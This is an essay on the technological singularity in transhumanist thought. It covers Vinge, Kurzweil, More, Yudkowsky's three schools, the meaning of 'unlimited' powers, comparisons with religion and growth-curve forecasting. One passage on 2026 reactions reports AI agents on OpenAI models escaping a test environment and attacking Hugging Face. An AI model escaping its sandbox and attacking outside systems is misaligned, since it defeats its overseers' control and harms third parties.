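# The technological singularity in transhumanist thought and the claim of effectively unlimited powers

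## Where the idea of the singularity came from and what it means

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a supposed future period in which greater-than-human intelligence makes technology change so fast that it transforms the world. The idea belongs mainly to transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to go beyond the present limits of the human body, mind and lifespan. Many transhumanists expect humanity, or its successors, to gain powers from the singularity over body, mind, matter and space so great that hardly any limit would matter in practice. Other transhumanists doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) will ever cause such a sudden change. Much of what transhumanists want, such as longer healthy lives or better memory, does not depend on a singularity.

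### From Condorcet to von Neumann

Hopes for unlimited human improvement are older than computers. In the 1790s the French philosopher Condorcet asked whether it was absurd to think the human race capable of it, and he took lifespan as an example. He conceded that people would not become immortal, but thought the average time between birth and wearing out might keep lengthening with no particular limit. He meant "unlimited" only in the sense that nobody could name an age beyond which medicine must fail, a claim that is much easier to defend than immortality.

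In 1957 the biologist Julian Huxley wrote that the human species could transcend itself as a whole, and he suggested "transhumanism" as the name for that belief. Neither Huxley's proposal nor Condorcet's requires a sudden break.

The idea of the singularity as a break in history comes from a conversation between the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague, Ulam recalled that they had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" past which human affairs could not go on as before. Ulam's one-sentence paraphrase does not mention thinking machines. The statistician I. J. Good added them in 1965, arguing that a machine cleverer than any person could design machines cleverer still.

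### Vinge's essay of 1993

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made the term famous with a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. Within thirty years, he forecast, people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and shortly afterwards the human era would end. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, named four routes to such an intelligence:

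- computers that "wake up" with superhuman intelligence;
- large computer networks that wake up, together with their users, as one superhuman entity;
- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent;
- biological improvement of the human intellect.

Vinge was confident partly because he saw four possible routes to superhuman intelligence. But by his own account, all except the biological one depend largely on better computer hardware, so a stall in hardware would delay three of them at once.

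Vinge also based his dates on hardware. Computing power had grown along a steady curve for decades, and from that he said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He deliberately gave calendar years because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. The thirty years in Vinge's opening forecast ended in 2023, but his window has a few years left.

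The trend in computing power supported only rough predictions. Vinge described a workshop in August 1992 at which most participants thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A few thought the largest machines were already within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe, which could leave the machines short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months to two years, the smaller gap closes in fifteen to twenty years and the larger one in fifty to sixty-six, so not before the 2040s.

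Vinge based his expectation of runaway progress on a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection, which tests variants by whether they survive. People can imagine what their plans would lead to and drop the bad ones, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than selection could. Vinge argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would outpace human thought as thoroughly as human thought outpaced selection. This faster progress would include creating still more intelligent entities in still less time.

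Vinge's argument explains how progress could speed up but not by how much. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem in an e-mail list debate in which Vinge took part (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Hanson observed that history does not fit the idea that the speed of progress follows the speed of the processors behind it. Progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and in the twentieth century computers became vastly faster without much change in the pace of progress. Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, replied that computers might so far have been too weak to matter and could start to contribute past some threshold. His reply preserves Vinge's argument but leaves no grounds for predicting when that threshold will be reached.

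Vinge called the event a singularity because it is "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". In astrophysics, a singularity is a place where gravity is so strong that the usual equations stop making sense. The 2026 essay *Is This the Singularity?* compares this to dividing by zero, and acknowledges that Vinge may not have meant the analogy strictly. Mathematicians also speak of a finite-time singularity, where some quantity in a model goes to infinity at a definite date. Vinge's definition requires a change large enough to make existing models useless, but no quantity has to become infinite. The change must also involve superhuman intelligence, which he called the essence of the matter. He thought that without it, ordinary progress of the kind von Neumann had in mind would produce technical riches that people never properly absorbed.

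He also described a world in which none of this happens. Hardware improvement levels off in the early 2000s because nobody manages to automate the increasingly complex design work it depends on. Very powerful computers exist, but none ever becomes self-aware. People would probably remember the period as a golden age, but it would also be the end of progress. Vinge took this possibility seriously. When he ranked the outcomes on the e-mail list in 1998, he put a failure to master the complexity of software second, just behind a very sudden takeoff.

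Vinge was sure that if the singularity can happen, it will. He reasoned that every advance in automation brings a commercial, military or even artistic advantage, so a law against it would only ensure that someone else got there first. He recommended pursuing the singularity through what he called intelligence amplification, meaning closer cooperation between people and computers, and suggested mixed human and computer teams at chess tournaments as one place to begin. He argued that building on the human mind should be easier than working out what a mind is and then making one. Transhumanists had a further reason to favor this approach, since people would become superhuman themselves. Vinge had hoped to find that it was also clearly safer, but he admitted that he could not show this.

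### The Extropians, the singularitarians and Kurzweil

By then transhumanists had begun to organise. Max More and Tom Morrow published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. More included "boundless expansion" among the principles of his extropianism. Many people first encountered transhumanist ideas on the institute's e-mail list, where Hanson and Vinge argued. Some people in these circles wanted to bring about the singularity deliberately and called themselves singularitarians.

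After the 1998 debate, Hanson complained that many people on the list expected some big, fast change, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it. He had tried to focus the discussion on Vinge's version, which Vinge then reduced to two statements, that superhuman intelligence is a plausible result if technical progress continues and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". Hanson thought this amounted to little more than "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that it left Vinge's striking opinions about speed and date outside the concept and undefended. The complaint seems fair. Someone can accept both statements and still expect a slow transition, which Vinge himself listed as a possibility and called a "soft takeoff".

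Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, popularized the term with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Vinge had given a range of years, but Kurzweil used exponential trends to predict human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity, when people merge with their machines, in 2045. According to Mediafax's *„Profetul” singularității*, a Romanian news report, he pictures tiny robots entering the brain through the capillaries and helping to multiply human intelligence a millionfold by 2045. His sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer* (June 2024), keeps both dates.

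### Three claims under one name

By 2007 the word "singularity" had come to cover largely unrelated claims. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who had taken part in the Extropians' debate, sorted them into three schools on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), which supported his work. He gave each school a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

Kurzweil's school of accelerating change starts from the observation that advances in technology speed up further advances. Change is faster now than it was 500 years ago, and it was faster then than 5,000 years ago, so, it argues, people who expect the coming decades to resemble the last ones will be wrong. The strong form of the claim is that technology follows smooth, typically exponential curves that let us predict fairly precisely when new inventions will arrive.

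Yudkowsky called Vinge's school, which uses "singularity" in its original sense, the event horizon school, after the boundary around a black hole beyond which no light escapes. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all social and technological progress so far, and that a world with better minds in it will differ in kind from this one. Its strong claim is that you would have to be at least as intelligent as a superhuman intelligence to know what it would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable.

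Good and Yudkowsky represent the intelligence explosion view. If intelligence is the source of technology, then technology that improves intelligence creates a feedback loop, in which smarter minds can make themselves smarter still. In the strong version, this resembles a nuclear chain reaction. Each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and intelligence rises far beyond the human level before physical limits stop it.

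Any of the three core claims can hold while the other two fail. Technology might keep accelerating for centuries with humans doing all the inventing, which is what von Neumann's remark describes if taken at face value. Biologists might produce a few people whose thoughts nobody else can follow, but who find the next increase in intelligence too hard to achieve. That would be an event horizon without an intelligence explosion, and the pace of change might stay about the same. An intelligence explosion could also begin after a long period of little technical progress, if somebody found a design that can improve itself, and the resulting world could be one that today's physicists would find quite easy to describe.

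The core claims lend each other some support, as Yudkowsky noted, but the strong versions contradict each other. Anyone who predicts life in 2099 by extending today's growth curves past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, because he is trying to outguess minds better than his own. He also contradicts the strong explosion claim, because minds running at the speed of transistors would progress faster than the old curve predicts. Vinge's essay combines all three schools. He took his dates from a growth curve, expected a runaway, and concluded that the result was unknowable. The schools need different evidence, because a steady rise in computing power bears on accelerating change but doesn't show whether a machine can improve its own design.

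Yudkowsky also recorded an older definition, from the Extropians' FAQ, under which the singularity is the moment when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He dismissed this as a definition without an argument. Its one merit is the assumption that the acceleration will end.

### If the future is unknowable, so are its powers

The strong event-horizon claim is a serious problem for anyone who promises boundless powers. If the world after the singularity is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can predict that people in it will live as long as they please or rearrange matter at will. Their powers might be enormous, but they might also run into obstacles that no one today has thought of, or belong to minds that see no point in using them.

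Writers on the singularity have often said that what follows it can't be predicted, and then predicted it. Vinge declared the old models void, but in the same essay wrote that in the best case immortality would be achievable, or at least a life as long as the universe can support. In the debate among Finney and colleagues, he cheerfully admitted that he liked to speculate about the post-human world and had no business doing so. Kurzweil dates the singularity to 2045 and, according to Mediafax, has described what nanotechnology will do for human bodies and brains in the 2040s and 2050s.

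Dropping the word "absolutely" resolves the problem, as Finney argued in 1998 by taking literally the popular comparison that humans will understand posthumans about as well as insects understand humans. Insects understand nothing, but evolution has given them a rough model of the world that, at its own level of detail, works on people. Butterflies avoid large animals, including humans, while lice and cockroaches live off humans with great success. Finney concluded that humans might likewise foresee some broad features of what far greater minds will do without coming close to understanding their thoughts.

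The comparison is less reassuring than he thought. Cockroaches adapted to living with humans over many generations, and the species that failed to adapt died out, so we see only the survivors. Even the survivors' understanding of people does not prepare them for insecticide. Humans would meet superhuman minds without any such history of adaptation.

The limits on a superintelligence are easier to predict than its actions. Yudkowsky illustrated the strong claim with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, arguing that to know where it will move, you must play as well as it does. That is true, but even a beginner can be certain that the rules will keep its bishops on their diagonals, and fairly confident about who will win. The laws of physics would bind a superintelligence in the same way, at least so far as physicists have those laws right. Some kinds of superhuman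 mind would also be easier to predict than others. Vinge distinguished "weak" superhumanity, a mind of human quality that runs faster, from the "strong" kind, whose thoughts are of a different order. He remarked that a dog's mind running at very high speed might never arrive at a human insight. Very fast humans would presumably remain human enough for others to guess what they want, so the case for an event horizon depends almost entirely on the strong kind.

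So the forecast of vast powers can survive if its defenders take the event horizon to mean that the future beyond it is hard to predict, not impossible. They then need two separate arguments. They can use physics to establish the upper limit on those powers. To argue about how close anyone will get to that limit, they need some reason to think that greater intelligence reliably leads to greater power.

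### "We are in the singularity"

Vinge predicted that the idea of the singularity would become commonplace as the event drew near. In 2025 and 2026 the heads of AI companies made it commonplace, though they would have had commercial reasons to talk this way whether or not the event was near. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in his blog post of 10 June 2025, *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He added that so far it felt much less weird than it should. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported a heated debate on social media. The blogger thezvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accused Altman of trying to persuade readers that everything would be fine when, by default, it clearly would not be.

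A year later Altman dropped the metaphor. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast in July 2026, and predicted that the result would be "hugely positive". He was not describing an event horizon in Yudkowsky's strong sense, because no one could predict what lies beyond one. The interview came out days after news that AI agents running on OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, wrote "We are in the Singularity" in reply to a post that mentioned the attack.

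In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) put these claims to Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech, who disagreed. Jackson said that escaping the sandbox was only part of the singularity, and that an AI would also have to set its own goals and sustain itself. These agents, he said, were pursuing a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down. His test is stricter than Vinge's in requiring an AI to set its own goals, since a machine might speed up science beyond recognition while pursuing only goals that humans chose. Altman's test is looser. He describes a transformation that begins while people are still in control and daily life looks normal, so almost any new AI capability can be taken as a sign of it.

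On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, together with the company's model Claude. Two days later Musk wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity" (Mint, *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*). His post named no model and offered no specific evidence (El Cronista, *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*, 2026). Some outlets treated the problem as solved, but Giella (2026) reported on 23 November in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that nobody had yet checked the proof.

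Even if the proof is sound, one theorem, however famous, does not establish superintelligence, which usually means an intellect far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The AI researcher Yann LeCun made a related objection within hours, which NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) prints in full. He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about twenty hours, yet no car drives itself in all conditions, and robots cannot come close to what an eight-year-old does untrained. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". His examples are bodily skills, however, and a defender of Musk could answer that the definition concerns intellectual work. LeCun's objection is stronger against the further claim that superintelligence would transform the world, because much of the world consists of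 things that someone or something must physically handle.

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, reacted to the same proof with alarm. He wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and that humanity could hardly keep control over AI that improves itself without constraint. Yet Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, also reports that Wang called it "lazy thinking" to regard superintelligence as inevitable, as Vinge did in 1993.

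Kurzweil still predicts that the singularity will come in 2045. Discussing his 2024 book on the radio programme Science Friday, he conceded that the milestone he had set for 2029 would probably come sooner. Asked whether the singularity might also come early, he said he was sticking with 2045.

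## What the promised powers are and in what sense they are unlimited

Transhumanist writers repeatedly describe five powers: an end to ageing, larger minds, control of matter molecule by molecule, material abundance, and the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. They often call these powers boundless or unlimited, but few mean that they are infinite. An objection that refutes those few may not affect the others' forecasts.

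### The five powers

More's *The Extropian Principles* (1996) lists "an unlimited lifespan" among the Extropians' aims. More supported biomedical research into ageing. He also mentioned biostasis (preserving a body in the hope that later medicine can revive it) as an interim measure, and uploading (transferring a personality from a biological body into something better) as a long-term possibility. Kurzweil promised slightly less in *The Six Epochs* (The Kurzweil Library, 2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*. He wrote that people will be able to live as long as they want, and added that this is subtly different from saying they will live forever.

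A lifespan can have no maximum and still end for everybody. Suppose medicine abolished ageing, so that everyone permanently kept the death rate of a fairly young adult, say one in a thousand each year. People would live a thousand years on average. No age would be impossible to reach, but only about one person in 22,000 would live to ten thousand.

Kurzweil's figures for the mind are much larger. He predicted that by 2100 the machine part of our minds would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than the unaided human mind. He started from the slowness of neurons, which take several million times as long as electronic circuits to perform a basic operation. He had already explained how he estimates the brain's computing speed in an exchange with Max More, *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002). He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections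 per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10^16 calculations per second.

"More powerful" here means "performs more calculations", and nobody knows how much a given increase in calculation improves understanding. In some fields the improvement is slight. For example, small errors in a weather forecast grow so quickly that a computer a trillion times faster could not predict the weather anywhere near a trillion times further ahead.

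The hope of controlling matter at the molecular scale comes mostly from Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986), which More put on his reading list for Extropians. Drexler imagined tiny machines that build products molecule by molecule. Kurzweil predicted that in the 2020s, devices based on this technology would make almost any physical product from cheap raw materials and information. Only a few years of that decade remain, and today's 3D printers, which shape a limited range of materials, are still very far from doing this.

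Kurzweil brought up these devices to answer the worry that if people stop dying, the Earth will fill up and run short of everything. He replied that people who worry about this overlook other changes, since nanotechnology and advanced AI would be creating wealth on just as radical a scale. His reply is fair if the wealth arrives in time. But More thought it fairly likely that people would achieve very long lives before superintelligence, in which case they would have to manage for a while without one of Kurzweil's two sources of wealth.

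More had his own reasons for expecting abundance. He argued that market prices encourage people to conserve scarce resources, find substitutes and invent, and that moving into space would enormously increase the supply of energy and materials. Only moving into space would raise the total supply, since prices can make resources go further but can't increase the energy the Earth receives from the Sun.

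That leaves the cosmos, where Kurzweil is the most ambitious. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, mostly according to where it keeps its information:

1. physics and chemistry, with information in the structure of atoms;
2. biology, with information in DNA;
3. brains, with information in patterns of neurons;
4. technology, with information in hardware and software designs;
5. the merger of technology with human intelligence;
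6. the universe "wakes up", as intelligence spreads through its matter and energy.

On this account, each epoch uses the information-processing methods of the previous one to create the next. The singularity begins in the fifth epoch and spreads beyond the Earth in the sixth. In *The technology of universal intelligence*, a 2003 interview in What Is Enlightenment?, Kurzweil said that we will ultimately saturate all the matter and energy in our area of the universe with our intelligence.

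The first four epochs summarise things that have happened, while the last two are predictions. Listing them together adds no evidence for the predictions. The fact that evolution produced brains on Earth over billions of years is very little evidence that people will ever fill a galaxy with thinking matter.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had imagined a comparable expansion in *Mind Children* (1988), but with intelligent robots as our heirs. More summarised Moravec's vision for Kurzweil and pointed out that humans have no guaranteed place in it. In the happier versions, superintelligent machines kindly raise people to their level by uploading them.

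Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, describes the promised powers without listing them. He calls a civilization technologically mature when it has come close to the greatest feasible productivity and control over nature. This definition includes powers that nobody has thought of yet and excludes impossible ones. But you would need to know a great deal of physics and engineering to say which powers it covers, and it gives no reason to think that any civilization will reach technological maturity.

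Yudkowsky, at seventeen, went further and refused to describe the powers. In *Sites*, Yudkowsky (1996) introduced his essay *Staring into the Singularity* as an attempt to drive home how incomprehensible smarter-than-human beings would be, and said it explains why discussing life after the singularity is futile. He also offered an interim meaning of life, "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" The hurry makes sense only if one already trusts these incomprehensible beings to do something good with their powers.

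### Literally infinite, endlessly growing, or merely enormous

Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, meant infinity literally. In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) he supposed that the universe will one day stop expanding and collapse to a single point. As it shrank, it would get hotter, and the energy available to anyone living in it would grow without limit. Living things could use that energy to think faster and faster, fitting infinitely many thoughts into the finite time remaining, and so experience that time as endless.

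According to the philosopher John Leslie's review *Anyone for Eternity* in the London Review of Books, Tipler argued that these minds would be eager to fuse into a single person, the Omega Point, with infinite knowledge and power. To keep control of the universe, they would also need to know everything about us, so they would simulate every dead person in full detail. Tipler held that such a simulation is the dead person, resurrected.

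According to a summary on the website aleph.se, this requires several conditions. The universe must not collapse too fast, or signals could not cross it infinitely many times. It must collapse unevenly enough for life to draw energy from space contracting at different rates in different directions, but not so unevenly that some regions lose contact with others. There must also be particles in which life can store ever more information at ever higher temperatures.

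In 1998 two teams of astronomers measuring distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, so there is no sign of the collapse that Tipler's theory requires. He has since argued that living things could stop the acceleration. The theory then has to assume that life can gain enormous power over the universe in order to conclude that life's power will become infinite.

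A quantity can also grow without limit while remaining finite at every moment, as when someone counts forever. Max More's language fits this idea best, and he kept revising it. In the 1992 version of his principles, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, "Boundless Expansion" ended with "infinite existence". By 1996 the ending was "advancing without end". In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) renamed the principle "Perpetual Progress", replaced both the "unlimited" lifespan and the goal of immortality with "indefinite" lifespans, and dropped the ambition to master reality beyond any currently foreseeable limits. In a later version, The Rational Argumentator's *Principles of Extropy*, the lifespan is "open-ended".

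More explained the new name as a shift in focus, though it looks like a retreat from infinity. More (1996), in *Re*, told other members of the Extropians' e-mail list that he had considered "Limitless Improvement" and "Boundless Improvement" while preparing the revision. Four years later, a list member complained that "Perpetual Progress" was the opposite of "Boundless Expansion". More (2000), in *Re*, answered with some annoyance that the old name had sounded to many people like growth for its own sake, as if Extropians wanted to pave over the universe, and that the new one focused on improvement. He did not say that he had accepted a limit.

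Max More was stating aims, and people can seek an unlimited lifespan without predicting that they will get one. He wrote that no limits are "unquestionable", which commits him to questioning each limit but allows that some may remain. Even perpetual progress does not require unlimited growth. For example, someone who walks half the remaining distance to a wall every day makes progress forever but never gets past the wall.

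Kurzweil and Bostrom claim only that the powers will be effectively unlimited, meaning finite but so far above present needs that the limit hardly constrains anyone. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that growth rates would look almost vertical to unenhanced humans while remaining finite. Moravec had pointed out to him by e-mail in 1999 that if each new idea multiplies the effect of earlier ones instead of adding to it, the equations for computing power reach infinity at a definite date. Kurzweil told More in 2002 that he found this difficult to imagine and therefore assumed the formulas stop just short of infinity.

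He gave his reason in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, writing that "it is hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, quotes the remark in a footnote to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Ord is unsure whether anyone who models runaway AI progress believes that a real quantity will go to infinity. He thinks they typically expect their equations to stop matching reality before then.

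Kurzweil sometimes describes intelligence as though it had no limit. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he argued that it will "trump cosmology" and eventually become powerful enough to change the destiny of the universe. But he also talks of saturating matter with intelligence, which implies that matter has a finite capacity for it.

A critic can therefore prove that infinite power is impossible without refuting what Kurzweil and Bostrom mainly claim. If the part of the universe we can ever reach contains a finite amount of energy, that would rule out Tipler's Omega Point and energy use that rises forever, but not enormous powers. The Sun alone gives off roughly twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so even a thousandth of its output would be vast, though finite. Ord makes a similar point about AI. If capability levels off many orders of magnitude above where it started,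 a runaway curve could still describe most of the growth correctly.

Still, a distant limit doesn't by itself make powers effectively unlimited, because fast growth could reach it soon. Humanity's energy use would take about 1,500 years to match the Sun's full output if it grew by two percent a year, but only 44 years if it doubled every year. Forecasters who expect explosive growth therefore can't safely assume that the limit is too far away to matter.

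Some powers are also much closer to their limits than others, so anyone who claims that future powers will be effectively unlimited should specify which ones. Members of a civilization that used all the Sun's energy might live as long as they liked and own anything they could describe to a machine, but still be hardly better than we are at communicating across interstellar space. A reply from the nearest star would take more than eight years, because no signal travels faster than light.

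### A surge that people have to work for

Some transhumanists dislike picturing the singularity as a single great event that will deliver all this. In 2002, More told Kurzweil that he expected a "surge", a change from human to posthuman life that is very fast by historical standards but whose rate need not come anywhere near infinity. People would go through it in stages, with some far along while others had hardly started. He did not expect a self-improving AI to leave humans with no part to play, though he granted that this was possible.

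More's doubts about speed came partly from helping businesses deal with change. He had seen companies buy working software for managing customer relations and get nothing from it, because they had planned badly and had not changed their procedures or what they rewarded employees for. He also said that businesses had used computers for decades before the effect on productivity became evident in the mid-1990s. He concluded that the slower parts of technology and society would hold back the faster ones. He had no formal model of this and guessed that the delay might be from a couple of years to twenty.

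Kurzweil answered that people are adopting new technologies faster and faster, and that two world wars and the Great Depression had hardly disturbed the underlying trends. He also noticed that he and More barely disagreed about the date, since he expected the singularity around 2045 and More's best guess was the middle of the century.

Kurzweil and More did disagree on whether the singularity had to happen. Kurzweil thought it essentially impossible to halt technological progress. More considered the singularity highly likely but refused to call it inevitable, because thinkers had been proclaiming inevitable progress since the Enlightenment and he had learned to distrust such arguments. He also thought the word had bad effects on people. He already saw advocates of very long lives who apparently neither exercised nor ate healthily, because they trusted medicine to cure ageing before they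 died. He called people who wait for the singularity like this "Passive Singularitarians", and warned that descriptions like Vinge's came dangerously close to encouraging belief in a "Future Rapture".

More had been making this argument for years. In 1996 he defined faith in a better future as confidence that some external force, whether God, the State or extraterrestrials, will solve our problems. He objected that such faith makes people passive and dogmatic, and wanted an optimism that drives them to act. In 1998 he also rejected plans for a perfect society in favor of what he called an "extropia", an open framework in which people keep trying out institutions, including ones that others find foolish.

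His own writing shows some of the faith he criticised. In both the 1996 and 1998 versions, he assures readers that the unknown "will yield to the ingenious mind", which no amount of effort can guarantee. Passivity is not the only danger, because Yudkowsky's interim meaning of life called for frantic activity, and a person could work very hard at it without questioning much.

### Is it religion in technical form?

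Critics have gone much further than More and argued that the whole expectation is a religious hope in technical language. Some mock it as "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief of some Protestants that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven before the last days. The science writer John Horgan also compared it to religion in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He said he was perpetually astonished by smart people who believe preposterous things, and gave as examples Yudkowsky and the geneticist Francis Collins, who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan gave no argument that the two beliefs have anything in common besides being, in his view, preposterous.

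In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. The ancient writers saw the world as divided between good and evil, felt out of place in it, and expected God to replace it soon with a perfect one in which the faithful would have new and glorious bodies. Geraci found a similar pattern in the books about AI, whose writers set the machine mind against the biological body, feel trapped by that body's ignorance and mortality, and expect a transformed world in which people live on as software or in better bodies. They substitute evolution for God's plan and expect it to lead reliably in the right direction.

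The pattern fits Kurzweil well. In *The matter and energy in our vicinity will become infused…*, he even says that the singularity "will ultimately infuse the universe with spirit". But nobody in his future separates the righteous from the wicked, as God does in the ancient texts.

In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble argued that from the early Middle Ages some Christians came to see the practical arts as a way to recover the likeness to God that Adam had lost, and that the same longing later inspired people working on space travel, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering. He complained that engineers in pursuit of transcendence neglect what ordinary people need. Such neglect would be a reason to spend the money differently even if all the engineers' predictions were correct.

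As Publishers Weekly's review of *The Physics of Immortality* notes, Tipler borrowed the Omega Point from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist who believed that evolution is drawing all minds towards a final unity in God. Julian Huxley, who proposed the name "transhumanism", wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's main book. Kurzweil's sixth epoch resembles Teilhard's vision, but that alone does not show that Kurzweil got the idea from him.

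Another link is Russian cosmism, a movement of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Its founder, the Moscow librarian and Orthodox Christian Nikolai Fedorov, taught that humanity's common task was to use science to resurrect all its dead ancestors and to settle other worlds to make room for them. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who had met Fedorov as a young man, wrote that the Earth is the cradle of humanity but one cannot stay in the cradle forever. *The Principles of Extropy*, an admiring retrospective from the Lifeboat Foundation, quotes the line, and More used the same image in 1996 when he predicted a "graduation from Earth", the cradle of human intelligence. But by then space enthusiasts everywhere were repeating Tsiolkovsky's phrase, so More's use of it is poor evidence that he inherited Fedorov's religion.

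Kurzweil and More responded differently to the comparison with religion. Kurzweil suggested that people may long for salvation because they are anticipating the singularity, in which case it was the religions that hijacked the idea. More saw no evidence that anyone designed us, so he asked who could have given us such a longing for that purpose. He suggested instead that people who feel helpless in front of a problem like to believe that some higher power can solve it, whether a god, a government or a tax accountant.

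The usual reply to Geraci and Noble, which is correct, is that neither the origin of a belief nor its resemblance to another belief settles whether it is true. In 1931, for example, Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had expanded from a single primeval atom. Some scientists distrusted the idea because it sounded like Genesis, but observations of galaxies and of radiation left over from the early universe showed that it was broadly right. Whether a machine can improve its own design is likewise a question about machines, which neither Fedorov nor the Book of Revelation can help answer. Geraci was mainly describing a pattern of belief, which he could do without claiming that the pattern refutes anything.

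The comparison can still help us judge how far to trust people who hold the belief. Someone who badly wants to live forever and thinks the singularity would allow it has a motive to accept weak evidence that it will come in time. Kurzweil was born in 1948 and would be 97 in 2045. More noted that, by his own best guess, he would be in his eighties or nineties when the singularity came, and said he hoped he was being too pessimistic.

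In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used a collection of published predictions about AI to test whether dates like these reflect wishful thinking. They found no clear tendency for people to expect human-level AI just before the end of their own lives. But over a third of the predictors placed it fifteen to twenty-five years after the time of writing, which is soon enough to be exciting but too far off for anyone to be proved wrong soon. The dates therefore do seem biased, though apparently not simply by fear of death.

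Enthusiasm can also affect how people interpret the word "unlimited". Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, recalled reading Vinge's remark that the world would pass beyond our understanding and thinking, "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." Plenty of scientists tell similar stories about books they read when young, so this reaction alone is no sign of irrationality. But a reader this enthusiastic can easily take "unlimited" to mean infinite when the author, if pressed, would defend only powers that are very large but finite.

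The bias can do little to distort the figure for the Sun's output, which anyone can look up. It can much more easily distort a writer's predictions when they move from what physics allows to what people now alive will receive, and in which decade. Kurzweil bases his predicted dates on curves of accelerating growth.

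## Reading the future from accelerating growth curves

Some people expect the singularity because they think history is already accelerating towards it. They take something with a long record, such as computing power, world population or economic output, find that it has grown faster and faster, and extend the curve. They can argue this way without a theory of how artificial minds would work, and critics are left to explain why such an old pattern should stop now.

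### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave the best-known version. He claimed that every evolutionary process speeds up, and he counted technology as a continuation of biological evolution. His reasoning has four steps:

1. Each stage of the process produces better methods, which help to produce the next stage. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's.
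2. The speed and cost-effectiveness of the process therefore grow exponentially, multiplying by the same factor in every period.
3. Success attracts money. As computers become better value, people spend more on them and on improving them, so the exponential rate itself rises.
4. Any one method, or "paradigm", eventually runs out of room. Another then replaces it and the growth continues.

Kurzweil's main evidence came from computing, where progress can be measured. He plotted how many instructions per second a thousand dollars would buy on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic scale, but his points curved upwards. Computing per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and about every year by the time he wrote.

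The machines belonged to five successive paradigms: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only integrated circuits. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional chips to take over.

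Kurzweil added a small mathematical model. If computing power is proportional to what engineers know, and their knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, the result is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers also grows exponentially, the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself rises exponentially. The solution Kurzweil printed contains an error, because its growth rate rises only linearly, but his equations do have a double-exponential solution. Even a double exponential is finite on every date, so the model does not imply any particular year for the singularity.

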